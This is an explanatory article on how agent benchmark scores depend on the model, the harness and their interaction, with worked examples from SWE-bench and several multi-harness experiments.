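# Why Agent Harnesses Are Hard to Evaluate, and Why Interacting Agents Are Harder

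## What an agent harness is and how an agent is scored

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file, run a program or book a flight. The software, which engineers call the harness (or scaffold), gives the model information, carries out the operations specified in the model's output, and ends the run. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work this way, and so do agents that browse the web or deal with customers. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness.

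Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The usual score is the share of tasks solved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that such a test always measures the harness and the model together. The guide also defines an "evaluation harness", a separate program that hands out the tasks, records the runs and collects the grades. "Harness" alone usually means the agent's harness.

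### One bug through the loop

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, each taken from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents one from SymPy, an algebra library, as an example of a well-made task. SymPy's kernS function, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1) because it reads a variable, kern, before giving it a value. The agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code, and must produce a patch, which is a set of edits that fixes the bug.

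Suppose the agent runs in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately small harness. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes its loop. The harness first builds the context, the text the model will read, from general instructions on how to work followed by the bug report. The model replies with a proposed command, such as a search for the word "kern" in the file that the bug report points to. The command is only text until the harness runs it in an isolated copy of the project. The harness then adds whatever the command printed, along with any error, to the conversation. The model reads the longer conversation and proposes its next command.

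The record of all this is called the trajectory. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step example in which an agent opens the suspect file, corrects a faulty comparison and runs the tests. A run on the kernS bug could look much the same, with an extra step at the start to reproduce the crash. Many runs are far longer. Ayyad and colleagues counted 3.44 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) across 3,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, an average of more than a million per run.

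The run ends when the model submits its patch or reaches a limit enforced by the harness. For a SWE-bench task, the grader is a program that then runs two sets of tests, neither of which the agent sees. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For kernS, it checks that the function now returns 2*x/(x-1). The second set passes on the original code and must still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes both sets.

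An agent can fail a run without submitting a wrong answer. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) sorts 3,068 unsuccessful runs of mini-swe-agent, with three different models, by how they ended. In 2,075 of them, the agent submitted an incorrect patch. Another 820, a little over a quarter, reached the step limit. The remaining 173 ended with an empty patch, a patch that the grader could not evaluate, or an error from the service hosting the model. Because the step limit is a setting someone chose, the 820 failures reflect the setup as well as the model, but a higher limit would not necessarily have prevented many of them.

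*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid completion as a run that ends normally and produces something the grader can score, whether or not the answer is right. A valid completion can contain a wrong patch, and in 25 of the paper's runs the agent fixed the bug but the run ended abnormally.

### The six functions of a harness

Zhang and colleagues divide the work of a harness into six functions.

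| Function | What the harness does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Turns raw feedback into something the model can read | Cutting a long test log down to the lines that report errors |
| Building context | Selects the text that goes into the next model call | Replacing the early part of a long conversation with a summary |
| Controlling the loop | Starts each model call, retries after a failure, ends the run | Stopping after a fixed number of steps |
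| Acting | Turns a proposal into a real operation | Running a shell command |
| Updating memory | Keeps notes and files from one step to the next | Saving a to-do list for the model to reread later |
| Governing | Enforces permissions, budgets and checks | Asking the user before deleting a file |

Real harnesses combine these functions within a single step. According to its documentation, OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents, may shorten the history, query the model and run pending actions in one step, while a separate component rates the risk of each action before it runs. The functions also overlap. Guo and colleagues use almost the same six headings and list retries under both control and governance. The six functions are therefore better treated as terms for describing harnesses than as separate parts that an experimenter could replace one at a time.

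A harness can behave differently from one paper to another under the same name. Mini-swe-agent runs one command per step in *You don't need long context*, but in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* the model may issue several. A reader who knew only the name would assume that both papers used the same loop.

Zhang and colleagues place the environment (here, the SymPy code) and the rule for success outside the harness. The boundary between harness and model is less clear than the formula A = ⟨M, H⟩ suggests, because M can stand for several models. A harness might send planning to an expensive model and routine edits to a cheap one. The harness then also selects which model acts at each step, so it is no longer obvious how much of the benchmark score to attribute to each model and how much to the harness.

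### What moves a score besides the model

If an agent solves 60% of the tasks on a benchmark, that score depends only partly on the model. The harness, the tools, the machine, the company that serves the model, defects in the tasks, the grader, and chance can also affect it.

The harness can greatly affect an agent's score. According to Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking organization, switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI's 2024 post reports a larger difference on an easier subset of SWE-bench, where GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in an early system that mostly looked up relevant files and 28.3% in a later one. These figures come from leaderboard entries, so more than the harness may have changed between them. The official SWE-bench leaderboard accepts systems ranging from simple loops to ones that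 make several attempts and review them, and its maintainers keep a separate "Bash Only" list for people who want to compare models.

Tools come with the harness but are worth listing separately, because a developer can add or remove one without changing anything else. The only tool in mini-swe-agent is a shell, while OpenHands also has a file editor and a browser. A web search tool can change what a test measures, because the agent may find a page that reproduces the benchmark's solutions.

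The machine an agent runs on can affect its score because agents run real programs. If the machine has too little memory, a correct solution can crash, and it may crash the same way on every attempt. Machine problems also affect which tasks are scored. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on the 484 tasks that work on its infrastructure, and OpenAI once ran 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for a similar reason. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore cover different tasks.

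The same open model also performs differently depending on the provider, the company whose servers run it. When Epoch AI ran open models through several providers, some providers returned truncated answers and some refused requests because of rate limits. In one case the setting for how hard the model should reason never reached the provider, so the model scored the same at all three levels. Epoch AI calls the harness the biggest influence on overall performance but also calls the provider the biggest source of variation in results, and these claims are hard to reconcile. The harness figures come from SWE-bench Verified and the provider tests used other benchmarks, so they do not settle which matters more.

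Some tasks are defective. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes another SymPy task in which the agent receives a report of one bug while the hidden tests check the fixes for three. Models often repaired the bug they were told about and failed anyway. Defects can also push scores up. The original fixes are public, and every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the fixes or exact details of the problem statements from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for these reasons. (The kernS task is still a good illustration of how the scoring works, but it would be a poor test of a current model.)

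Graders also make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct number because of rounding. Finally, a model's output is usually partly random, so the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when every component works. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42).

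### Why question-and-answer tests are simpler

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is simpler to run than an agent benchmark. The evaluator puts each question and its four options into a template, the model replies once, and a short program extracts the letter. The model has no tools or files, the software doesn't have to manage a long conversation, and there are no later steps for an early mistake to spoil. The provider and chance still affect the score, and the evaluator still has to choose a prompt and a setting for randomness. When Epoch AI varied those two choices for one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores from repeated runs with a single setup varied about as much.

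Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, offer a formal way to draw the line. Let R_act be the best expected score of any strategy that can act, see the result and act again. Let R_once be the best expected score of any single reply. A task is agentic if

(R_act − R_once) / R_act > δ,

where δ is a threshold that depends on the task. If the best interactive strategy solves 80% of cases and the best single reply solves 20%, the left side is 0.75. Nobody can compute the best possible strategy for fixing bugs in SymPy, so in practice the definition works through three symptoms: later actions depend on earlier observations, important information is hidden until the agent looks for it, and the agent has to revise its plan as it learns. Kim and colleagues add that the line moves. A task that takes many steps today may need only one reply from a stronger model.

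The definition also explains why the list of influences is longer. If a task rewards acting on feedback, anything that shapes the feedback can affect the score, and in an agent the harness does most of that shaping.

### When there is more than one agent

A multi-agent system contains several agents whose actions or messages affect one another. In one form, a single developer builds a team of agents, chooses every model, writes every instruction and cares about the joint result. In the other, agents with different owners interact, as when a shopper's agent bargains with a seller's agent. No developer controls both sides, and the owners may want different things. Guo and colleagues mention a standard for such interactions, the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different vendors exchange messages.

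Some single-agent benchmarks include a milder version of the second form. In tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, another language model plays the customer. Epoch AI notes that the choice of customer model can noticeably change the tested agent's score.

Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four kinds of team. A single agent does all the work in one loop, and still counts as one agent if it uses tools or checks its own answers. In an independent team, the agents work without talking to each other, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks and collects the results, often over several rounds. In a decentralized team, every agent can message every other, and they debate until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some direct messages between the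 other agents.

These arrangements differ in the number of model calls they make as well as in which agents communicate. With three agents, ten steps per agent per round, and two rounds for any team that communicates, Kim and colleagues' formulas give about 10 model calls for a single agent, 30 for an independent team, and 60 for a centralized or decentralized team, ignoring the small overhead of combining results. If a 60-call team beats the single agent, the communication may have helped, or the extra calls alone may explain the improvement. Each member of that team also has its own model and harness, which affect its results in the ways already described, and its work depends on what the other members send it.

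A benchmark usually reduces all of this to one number. What can we learn from that number about the model, the harness or the team?

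## Separating model, harness and their interaction in theory

To find out what a benchmark score reveals about a model, an evaluator has to account for everything else that went into it. The standard method treats the score as a sum of separate effects. For model m running in harness h on task t:

score = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + τ_t + ε

- μ is the overall mean, the average over every model, harness and task in the experiment.
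- α_m is the model effect: how far the model's average across all the harnesses lies above or below the overall mean.
- β_h is the harness effect: how far the harness's average across all the models lies above or below the overall mean.
- γ_mh is the interaction effect: the part of the pair's average that the overall mean, the model effect and the harness effect do not predict. It is positive when a model and a harness do better together than their separate averages suggest.
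- τ_t is the task effect: how much easier or harder the task is than the average task.
- ε is chance, which makes two runs of the same pair on the same task come out differently.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) uses this sum to compare five models in five harnesses, but it averages over the tasks first and so needs no task effect. The definitions only work as intended if every model runs in every harness. Otherwise, one model might have a higher average than another only because it ran in better harnesses.

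The task effect is often the largest term. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, task difficulty accounts for 52.3% of the variation in scores and the choice of model and harness for 15.9%. The remaining 31.8% combines chance with the tendency of some agents to do well on particular tasks. A large task effect does not distort comparisons between agents if they all attempt the same tasks, because it adds the same amount to every agent's average score.

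Adding up percentage points has a drawback, which is that the sum can predict impossible scores such as 110%. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, avoid this by adding abilities instead:

P(success) = σ(model ability + harness ability − task difficulty)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose a better harness adds 0.7 to an agent's ability. If the agent had a 50% chance of solving a task, its chance rises to 67%; if it had a 90% chance, it rises to 95%. In percentage points the harness seems to help the weaker agent more, which would count as an interaction, even though both agents gained the same amount of ability. Some interactions therefore come from the choice of scale. But if an interaction reverses the order of two models, any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher also keeps the reversal.

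### A worked example with two models and two harnesses

Such a reversal appears in the results of *When Agents Fail* on SWE-bench-45, the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that human annotators expected to take an experienced developer at least an hour. The scores below are for two models, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in two coding harnesses, OpenCode and Codex CLI. Each model-harness pair attempted each task four times, so each score is the percentage of 180 runs that succeeded.

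| | OpenCode | Codex CLI | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 62.78 | 30.56 | 46.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.22 | 36.11 | 34.17 |
| Harness mean | 47.50 | 33.34 | 40.42 |

The overall mean is 40.42. MiniMax's model effect is 46.67 − 40.42 = +6.25 points, and OpenCode's harness effect is 47.50 − 40.42 = +7.08 points. If there were no interaction, MiniMax in OpenCode would score 40.42 + 6.25 + 7.08 = 53.75. It actually scores 62.78, so the interaction is

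62.78 − 53.75 = +9.03 points.

In a grid of two models and two harnesses, all four interactions have the same size. DeepSeek in Codex CLI also gets +9.03, and the other two pairs get −9.03.

The interaction is larger than the model effect, so which model is better depends on the harness. In OpenCode, MiniMax leads DeepSeek by 2 × (6.25 + 9.03), or about 30.6 points. In Codex CLI, the difference is 2 × (6.25 − 9.03), or about −5.6 points, so MiniMax trails. The interaction is also larger than the harness effect, so which harness is better depends on the model. Choosing by the averages alone would favor MiniMax and OpenCode, but MiniMax is the worse model in Codex CLI and OpenCode is the worse harness for DeepSeek.

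DeepSeek's 5.6-point lead in Codex CLI, from 65 successful runs against 55, could be due to chance. Its standard error is about 5 points if we treat the runs as independent, which is only roughly right because the same tasks recur. The evidence for the interaction is stronger, since its standard error is about 1.8 points. The finding that MiniMax depends far more than DeepSeek on the harness is therefore more reliable than the finding that DeepSeek is better in Codex CLI.

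The effects also depend on which models and harnesses are in the grid. A model effect compares one model with the others in the grid, across the grid's harnesses. When the grid includes all four models and all four harnesses that the paper ran on these tasks, MiniMax's model effect rises from +6.25 to about +11.8, while its interaction with OpenCode barely changes, at about +9.4.

### Why one harness per model is not enough

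Suppose a leaderboard listed only MiniMax in OpenCode and DeepSeek in Codex CLI. The gap would be 26.67 points. In the full grid, about 12.5 of those points come from the models and 14.2 from the harnesses, while the two interactions cancel. This split can't be worked out from the leaderboard alone, because adding ten points to MiniMax's model effect and subtracting ten from OpenCode's harness effect would leave both scores unchanged. The same is true of any other offsetting changes, including changes to the interaction.

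If the models had swapped harnesses, the leaderboard would show MiniMax at 30.56 and DeepSeek at 32.22, nearly a tie. Both leaderboards would be accurate, but a reader who took them as rankings of models would draw very different conclusions from the two.

Adding models to a leaderboard doesn't separate model effects from harness effects if each model is tested only with its own harness. Each new model adds one score but three unknowns: a model effect, a harness effect and an interaction. More tasks or runs only make the estimate of their sum more precise.

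Real leaderboards are close to this case. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed 166 entries on SWE-bench Verified and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. Statistical software will still divide up the variation, and here it attributed 53% to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the pair. But for most entries, the split between model and harness came mainly from the method's starting assumptions about how widely each varies. Bulut then narrowed the data to 35 entries in which every model had run in at least two harnesses and every harness with at least two models. In this subset, the harness's share fell to 14%, with an uncertainty range from 2% to 39%.

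We can correct for a harness by estimating how many points it adds and subtracting them from every entry that uses it, but only if interactions between models and harnesses are small. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine interactions on the same leaderboard and found six statistically significant. Agentless, for example, did better than EPAM's agent with GPT-4o and worse with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They conclude that a fixed correction for each harness cannot recover a ranking of the models. Their evidence is observational, because teams chose their own pairs of model and harness and may have tuned one to suit the other.

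Ge and colleagues, by contrast, leave the interaction out of their formula and still predict the results of new pairs well. Bulut's analysis helps to reconcile the two positions. The interaction accounts for only 5% of the variation in the overlapping entries, but statistical tests reject a formula that omits it. When Bulut predicted scores for pairs whose model and harness had each appeared only in other combinations, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Scores on the leaderboard run from 0.4% to 79.2%, so adding separate model and harness effects is accurate enough to tell a weak agent from a strong one. It is not accurate enough to rank the strongest agents, since Liu and colleagues report that the top thirty entries span just 8.8 points.

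Properly separating the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction requires a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets the minimum at two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks, machines and grading. The evaluator should also run each model-harness pair more than once, because a single run per pair can't separate the interaction from chance.

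Even then, the harness effect depends on what the evaluator counts as part of the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues would hold the stopping rules constant across the grid, whereas Wang and colleagues let each harness use its own. If one harness stops too early, its low score counts as a harness effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment but largely disappears in the one Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose.

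### Four questions and the designs that answer them

A crossed design shows where a score comes from, but many evaluators want to know something else. Evaluators may compare agents to answer any of at least four questions, and the four scores from SWE-bench-45 lead to different answers.

| Question | Design | Answer from the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| How do the models compare in a common harness? | Run every model in one unchanged harness | MiniMax leads by 30.6 points in OpenCode and trails by 5.6 in Codex CLI |
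| How good is each model in its best harness? | Try several harnesses per model, choose one on some tasks, score it on others | MiniMax 62.78, DeepSeek 36.11, if the choice needed no separate tasks |
| How good is the shipped product? | Run each model in its native harness, as customers receive it | None, because neither model's developer makes either harness |
| What is the most the model could do? | Keep improving the harness, tools and budget, and report the best result | At least 62.78 for MiniMax and at least 36.11 for DeepSeek |

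The best-harness comparison needs separate tasks for choosing a harness and measuring its performance, because picking the highest of several scores also selects for luck. If two harnesses are equally good for a model, the one that scores higher will usually look better than it is. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which crosses ten models with seven harnesses, chooses harnesses on one group of tasks and measures the gain on another. It compares choosing a separate harness for each model with choosing one for all of them, a decision that companies using several models also face. The evaluator should try the same number of harnesses with every model, or the comparison will favor the model that was tried with the most.

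A customer deciding which coding agent to buy should care about how the shipped product performs, and doesn't need to separate the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case where the product's score differs from the model's score in a common harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its native harness. The lower score is fairer to compare with other models' scores in the standard harness, while the higher one better predicts what a Claude Code user will get.

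A model's native harness is not necessarily its best. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 combinations of model and harness on three sets of tasks and finds that how well the native pairs did against the others depended on the tasks. The comparison did not fully match settings and counted only one run per task, so it is a reason to check whether the native harness is best, rather than evidence against native harnesses in general.

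For dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, evaluators need to know the most a model could do. A poor harness understates this, so the model seems safer than it is. If SWE-bench-45 measured a dangerous skill, and a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50%, MiniMax M3 wouldn't trigger them if it were tested only in Codex CLI, where it scored 30.56%. But anyone could then download OpenCode, which is open source, and raise the score to 62.78%. An attacker who could keep trying would do even better, because MiniMax M3 solved 82.22% of the tasks in OpenCode at least once in four attempts.

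One success in such a test proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves only that it failed with that harness, those tools and that budget. An average over harnesses is not relevant, because an attacker will not use an average harness. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, and those methods must match what potential misusers could do. Examples include better harnesses and tools, more computation and further training of the model. Even a careful search of this kind gives only a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later build a better harness.

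### The case for a common harness

For comparing models, the main alternative to a crossed design is a common harness, which requires far fewer runs. Ten models need ten sets of runs in one harness, but seventy if they are crossed with seven harnesses. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for a common harness. Its benchmark tests 14 models in a single harness, so a developer cannot gain an advantage by shipping a better one. The harness contains no special prompt, retry rule or other code for any particular model, which anyone can confirm by reading the source code.

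Ye and colleagues also argue that a common harness makes results reproducible. Product harnesses change from one release to the next, so a score from last month's version may be impossible to reproduce today. A common harness with a fixed version avoids this problem. The differences between versions can be large. According to Liu and colleagues, EPAM submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard three times, and the agent solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

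Identical code can still suit one model better than another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept the common harness as a valid design but point out that any standard harness contains design choices that interact with the models. In the worked example, each column is a fair common-harness comparison, yet a different model wins in each. In the additive model, comparing two models in one harness measures the difference between their model effects plus the difference between their interactions with that harness.

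*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar case on customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in each of three harnesses and by three tasks in a fourth. GPT-4o tied with Haiku in one harness and with Sonnet in another. Gaps of one to three tasks are too small to establish much about these models, but gaps of this size determine places on a leaderboard.

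The harness in *Claw-Eval* is modeled partly on Claude Code, so Ye and colleagues checked whether it favored Claude models. No family of models led on every measure, and the harness rejected 1.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tool calls as badly formed, compared with 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is decent evidence that the tool-call format isn't tailored to Claude, but weaker evidence that the harness suits all models equally. The overall rejection rate was 3.3%, higher than that of any of the six models listed, so at least one of the other eight must have had a higher rate still. A harness can also favor a model through the way it builds context or decides when to stop, which the rejection rate doesn't measure. Detecting an interaction between model and harness requires testing the models in a second harness, and *Claw-Eval* has only one.

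How much this matters depends on how close the models are. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Bulut estimated model effects for 25 models from their runs in other harnesses. These estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the same models' results in the benchmark's reference harness. A shared harness can therefore rank a wide range of models quite reliably, but close models could still swap places in another harness. To compare close models, the evaluator should add at least one more harness and check whether the order holds. Bulut recommends that leaderboards run every new model in a reference harness and a few strong models in every new harness, and that users test a model in the harness they plan to deploy.

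## Experiments that run the same models in several harnesses

The two-by-two example comes from a much larger experiment in *When Agents Fail*, in which Zhang and colleagues ran four models in each of four harnesses on six benchmarks, with four runs per task. Together with some extra reference systems, this produced 52,168 trajectories. An adapter gave every harness the same tasks, tool permissions and budgets but left its prompts, tools and loop unchanged. The researchers ran every combination except DeepSeek V4 Flash on two of the benchmarks, because that model cannot read images.

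For MiniMax M3, the effect of the harness depended heavily on the tasks:

| Benchmark | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 (software repair) | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| LOCA-Bench (planning over long inputs) | 24.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
| VitaBench (multi-step service requests) | 51.0 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 45.1 |

OpenCode's large lead over Codex CLI on software repair in the worked example did not carry over to the other tasks. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax scored four times as high in Codex CLI as in OpenCode, and on VitaBench the choice between the two harnesses hardly mattered. Codex CLI was the best harness on LOCA-Bench for all four models, so part of its advantage there does not depend on the model. MiniMax scored 87% on LOCA-Bench in Codex CLI, compared with 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same harness.

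The ranking of stronger models can also change with the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* includes 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In Pi, a minimal harness with four tools, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude went from leading by 8 percentage points to trailing by 30, a shift of 38 points. Each model ran each task only once per harness, but chance is unlikely to explain the shift because its standard error is about 12 points if we treat the runs as independent.

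Some pairings of model and harness do well on every set of tasks. Kimi K3, for example, got its best score in openJiuwen on all three sets, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. The researchers had to build the openJiuwen agent themselves from a framework, and on two of the sets they added a message telling the model how much time remained. That message can't fully explain the result, because Kimi K3 also did best in openJiuwen, by 6.9 points, on the set without it.

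Zhang and colleagues built an index to help companies choose one harness for all the models they use. For each model and benchmark, they divide a harness's score, counting only valid completions, by the score of the model's best harness. They average these ratios over the benchmarks and take the geometric mean over the models, which penalizes a harness that works badly with one of them. OpenCode gets 87.5 out of 100, Pi CLI 77.1, Codex CLI 73.6 and DeepAgents 64.2. OpenCode stays first if any one model or benchmark is left out, but Codex CLI overtakes Pi CLI if Kimi K2.7 is left out.

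### Runs that end normally without doing the work

On ClawMark, a benchmark of office workflows that span several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 did not always score higher in harnesses with more valid completions (runs that end normally with something to grade). Each row covers 400 runs.

| Harness | Valid completions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 11.96 |
| Pi CLI | 99.25% | 11.93 |
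| OpenCode | 88% | 70.36 |
| DeepAgents | 53.25% | 58.65 |

In Codex CLI, Kimi ended every run normally but earned very little credit. In DeepAgents, almost half of its runs ended abnormally, but those runs still contributed 17.4 of its 58.65 points because ClawMark gives partial credit for the state in which an agent leaves the files and records.

MiniMax M3 scored 58 on ClawMark in Codex CLI and Qwen3.6 scored 61, so Codex CLI can handle ClawMark. The problem is specific to Kimi in Codex CLI and Pi CLI. Zhang and colleagues looked for one possible cause, replies in which Kimi's reasoning included a planned action but no action or visible text followed. They found such replies in 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs and none of the others. Within each of these two harnesses, runs with such replies scored less than 1.3 points below those without, so the empty replies explain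 almost none of the 58-point gap between Codex CLI and OpenCode.

MiniMax in Codex CLI failed in the opposite way on AgentSkillOS, where agents must produce finished files. It scored 36.4 overall. Its valid completions averaged about 95, but only a little over a third of its runs were valid. To improve Kimi's low score, engineers would look at what the agent did before it stopped, whereas for MiniMax they would look at timeouts, error recovery and how the harness hands over the result.

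A model's rate of valid completions can also stay stable across harnesses while its success rate varies. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged between 91% and 94% valid completions in every harness across the four benchmarks it attempted, but its LOCA-Bench score ranged from 20.7% to 50.7%.

### Small gaps in score, larger gaps in finished work and cost

*Harness-Bench* uses ten models and seven harnesses, so it covers more pairs, but it runs each pair only once per task. Its 274 general tasks are workplace jobs, such as cleaning sales data or updating a register. A program checks three to seven parts of each deliverable and gives credit for every part that passes. A serious breach, such as disclosing sensitive data, reduces the task's score to zero.

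For nine of the ten models, the average score is 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in the best harness than in the worst. The exception is Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

Partial credit hides some of the harness's effect. GLM-5.3's average score was 70.3 in OpenCode and 68.6 in Codex, but the share of tasks on which it passed every check was 13.5 percentage points higher in OpenCode. An agent that gets the main decision right but leaves out a supporting document loses few points on its average score, though the person who asked for the work may have to redo it.

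In *Harness-Bench*, choosing a separate harness for each model, rather than one for all, raised the share of fully correct tasks by about 2.6 points on held-out tasks. The average score changed by no more than 0.14 points in either direction. So models and harnesses can interact without there being much to gain from matching them, at least on these tasks and with these harnesses.

Costs vary more than scores. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost 2.97 times as much as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full. *Finding the Right Fit* reports a similar case on Terminal-Bench 4, where GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the tasks in Pi for $4.66 each and 52% in DeepSeek Harness for $19.94 each.

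Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a much larger difference in token use. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen, and 1.55 million against 37,000 with MiniMax).

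A true ratio anywhere near 40 is doubtful. With Qwen, Goose's total works out to roughly 13,000 tokens per task over an average of 18 turns, or about 700 tokens per turn. That is implausibly low, because the model normally processes the whole conversation again at every turn. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different kind of record than the other two harnesses' totals, and they list token accounting among the possible reasons for the gap. On *Harness-Bench*, which has other tasks and models, Goose used 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode used 331,000. OpenCode probably did use more tokens than Goose in both experiments.

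A few extreme runs can also distort average token use. *When Agents Fail* reports that when Qwen3.6 ran in Pi CLI on a software-repair benchmark, 5% of the runs used about 83% of the tokens.

### Stronger models and simpler harnesses

A more capable model might need less help from its harness. *Harness-Bench* gives this some support, since models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). But the pattern holds only for average scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the grid, still varied by 9 points across harnesses in the share of tasks it fully completed.

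Starace (2026) registered the same prediction and three others before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. The study ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and reading files. GAIA's Level 2 questions are harder than its Level 1 questions. The first harness was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out in a fresh conversation.

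| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At least one model varies by 10 points or more on Level 1 | Supported: Claude Haiku 4.5 varied by 23 |
| Frontier models vary less than mid-tier models | Rejected overall: it failed on Level 2 |
| The three-role harness beats ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1 | Partly supported: it clearly did so on Level 2 only for Claude models |
| The plan-first harness does best on questions with files | Rejected: one comparison in ten agreed, and not after a correction for faulty runs |

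The second prediction failed. With the faulty runs removed, the gap between the best and worst harness on Level 1 shrank as the Claude models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. One reading is that Opus could answer the easy questions with little help from the harness but still benefited from it on the hard ones.

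Opus scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role harness, the largest gap in the study. This 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault stopped. The fault affected many of the Claude runs in the two structured harnesses. It occurred when an attempt to fetch a web page returned an unexpected error, so the remaining runs may have been easier than average. If the stopped runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The fair figure is probably between 14 and 28 points.

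The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. The 28-point difference therefore combines the effects of the loop and the tools, as Starace acknowledges. Comparing the two structured harnesses avoids this problem because they had identical tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86% of the Level 2 questions in the plan-first harness and 75% in the three-role harness. GPT-5.5's Level 1 scores in the two harnesses differed by less than a point.

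Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Freehand*, go further and argue that an elaborate harness limits a strong model. Their harness, from Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities, has a prompt of about 200 words that prescribes no workflow. The model gets a shell, sets its own time limits on commands, edits its own context and can check its usage so far. In 11 comparisons that used frontier models, *Freehand* outscored the companies' own harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) every time. Its average lead was 5.1 points, and it cost 49% less. With weaker models, the companies' harnesses did better.

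*Freehand* also beat a harness that had only a shell but fixed the workflow and time limits in advance. A short list of tools therefore can't explain its advantage, but letting the model set them might. Its designers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful. Their general conclusion, that the best harness for a stronger model leaves more decisions to the model, fits some models better than others. In *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra got its best scores in the lean harness Pi on two of the three task sets, while Claude Opus 5, also a frontier model, got its worst scores in Pi on two of the three.

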